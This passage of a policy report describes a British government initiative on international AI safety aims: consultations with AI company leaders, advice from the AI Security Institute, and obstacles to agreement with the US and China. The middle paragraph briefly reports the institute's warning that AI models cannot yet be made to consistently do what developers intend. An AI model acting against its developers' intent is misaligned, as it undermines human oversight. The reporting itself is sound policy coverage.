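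According to the British government's announcement, Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked Amodei and Hassabis how worried they were and what governments should do. The announcement doesn't mention similar calls to university researchers, unions or rights groups, and none of the four aims deals directly with discrimination or job losses.

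Burnham also took advice from the government's AI Security Institute, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Its leaders warned him in a letter that nobody has a reliable way to make an AI model consistently do what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Faisal names the institute's director as Henry de Zoete, apparently the same person who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and was a lead author of the Oxford memo. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so its scientists may shape the text more than company executives do. Yoshua Bengio and the Ada Lovelace Institute would both support the aim of independent checks, but the four aims don't specify whether the checks would be compulsory.

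Getting agreement will be difficult. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Citing Politico, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on stricter wording without the two largest AI powers, but most frontier developers would then be outside its members' jurisdiction.
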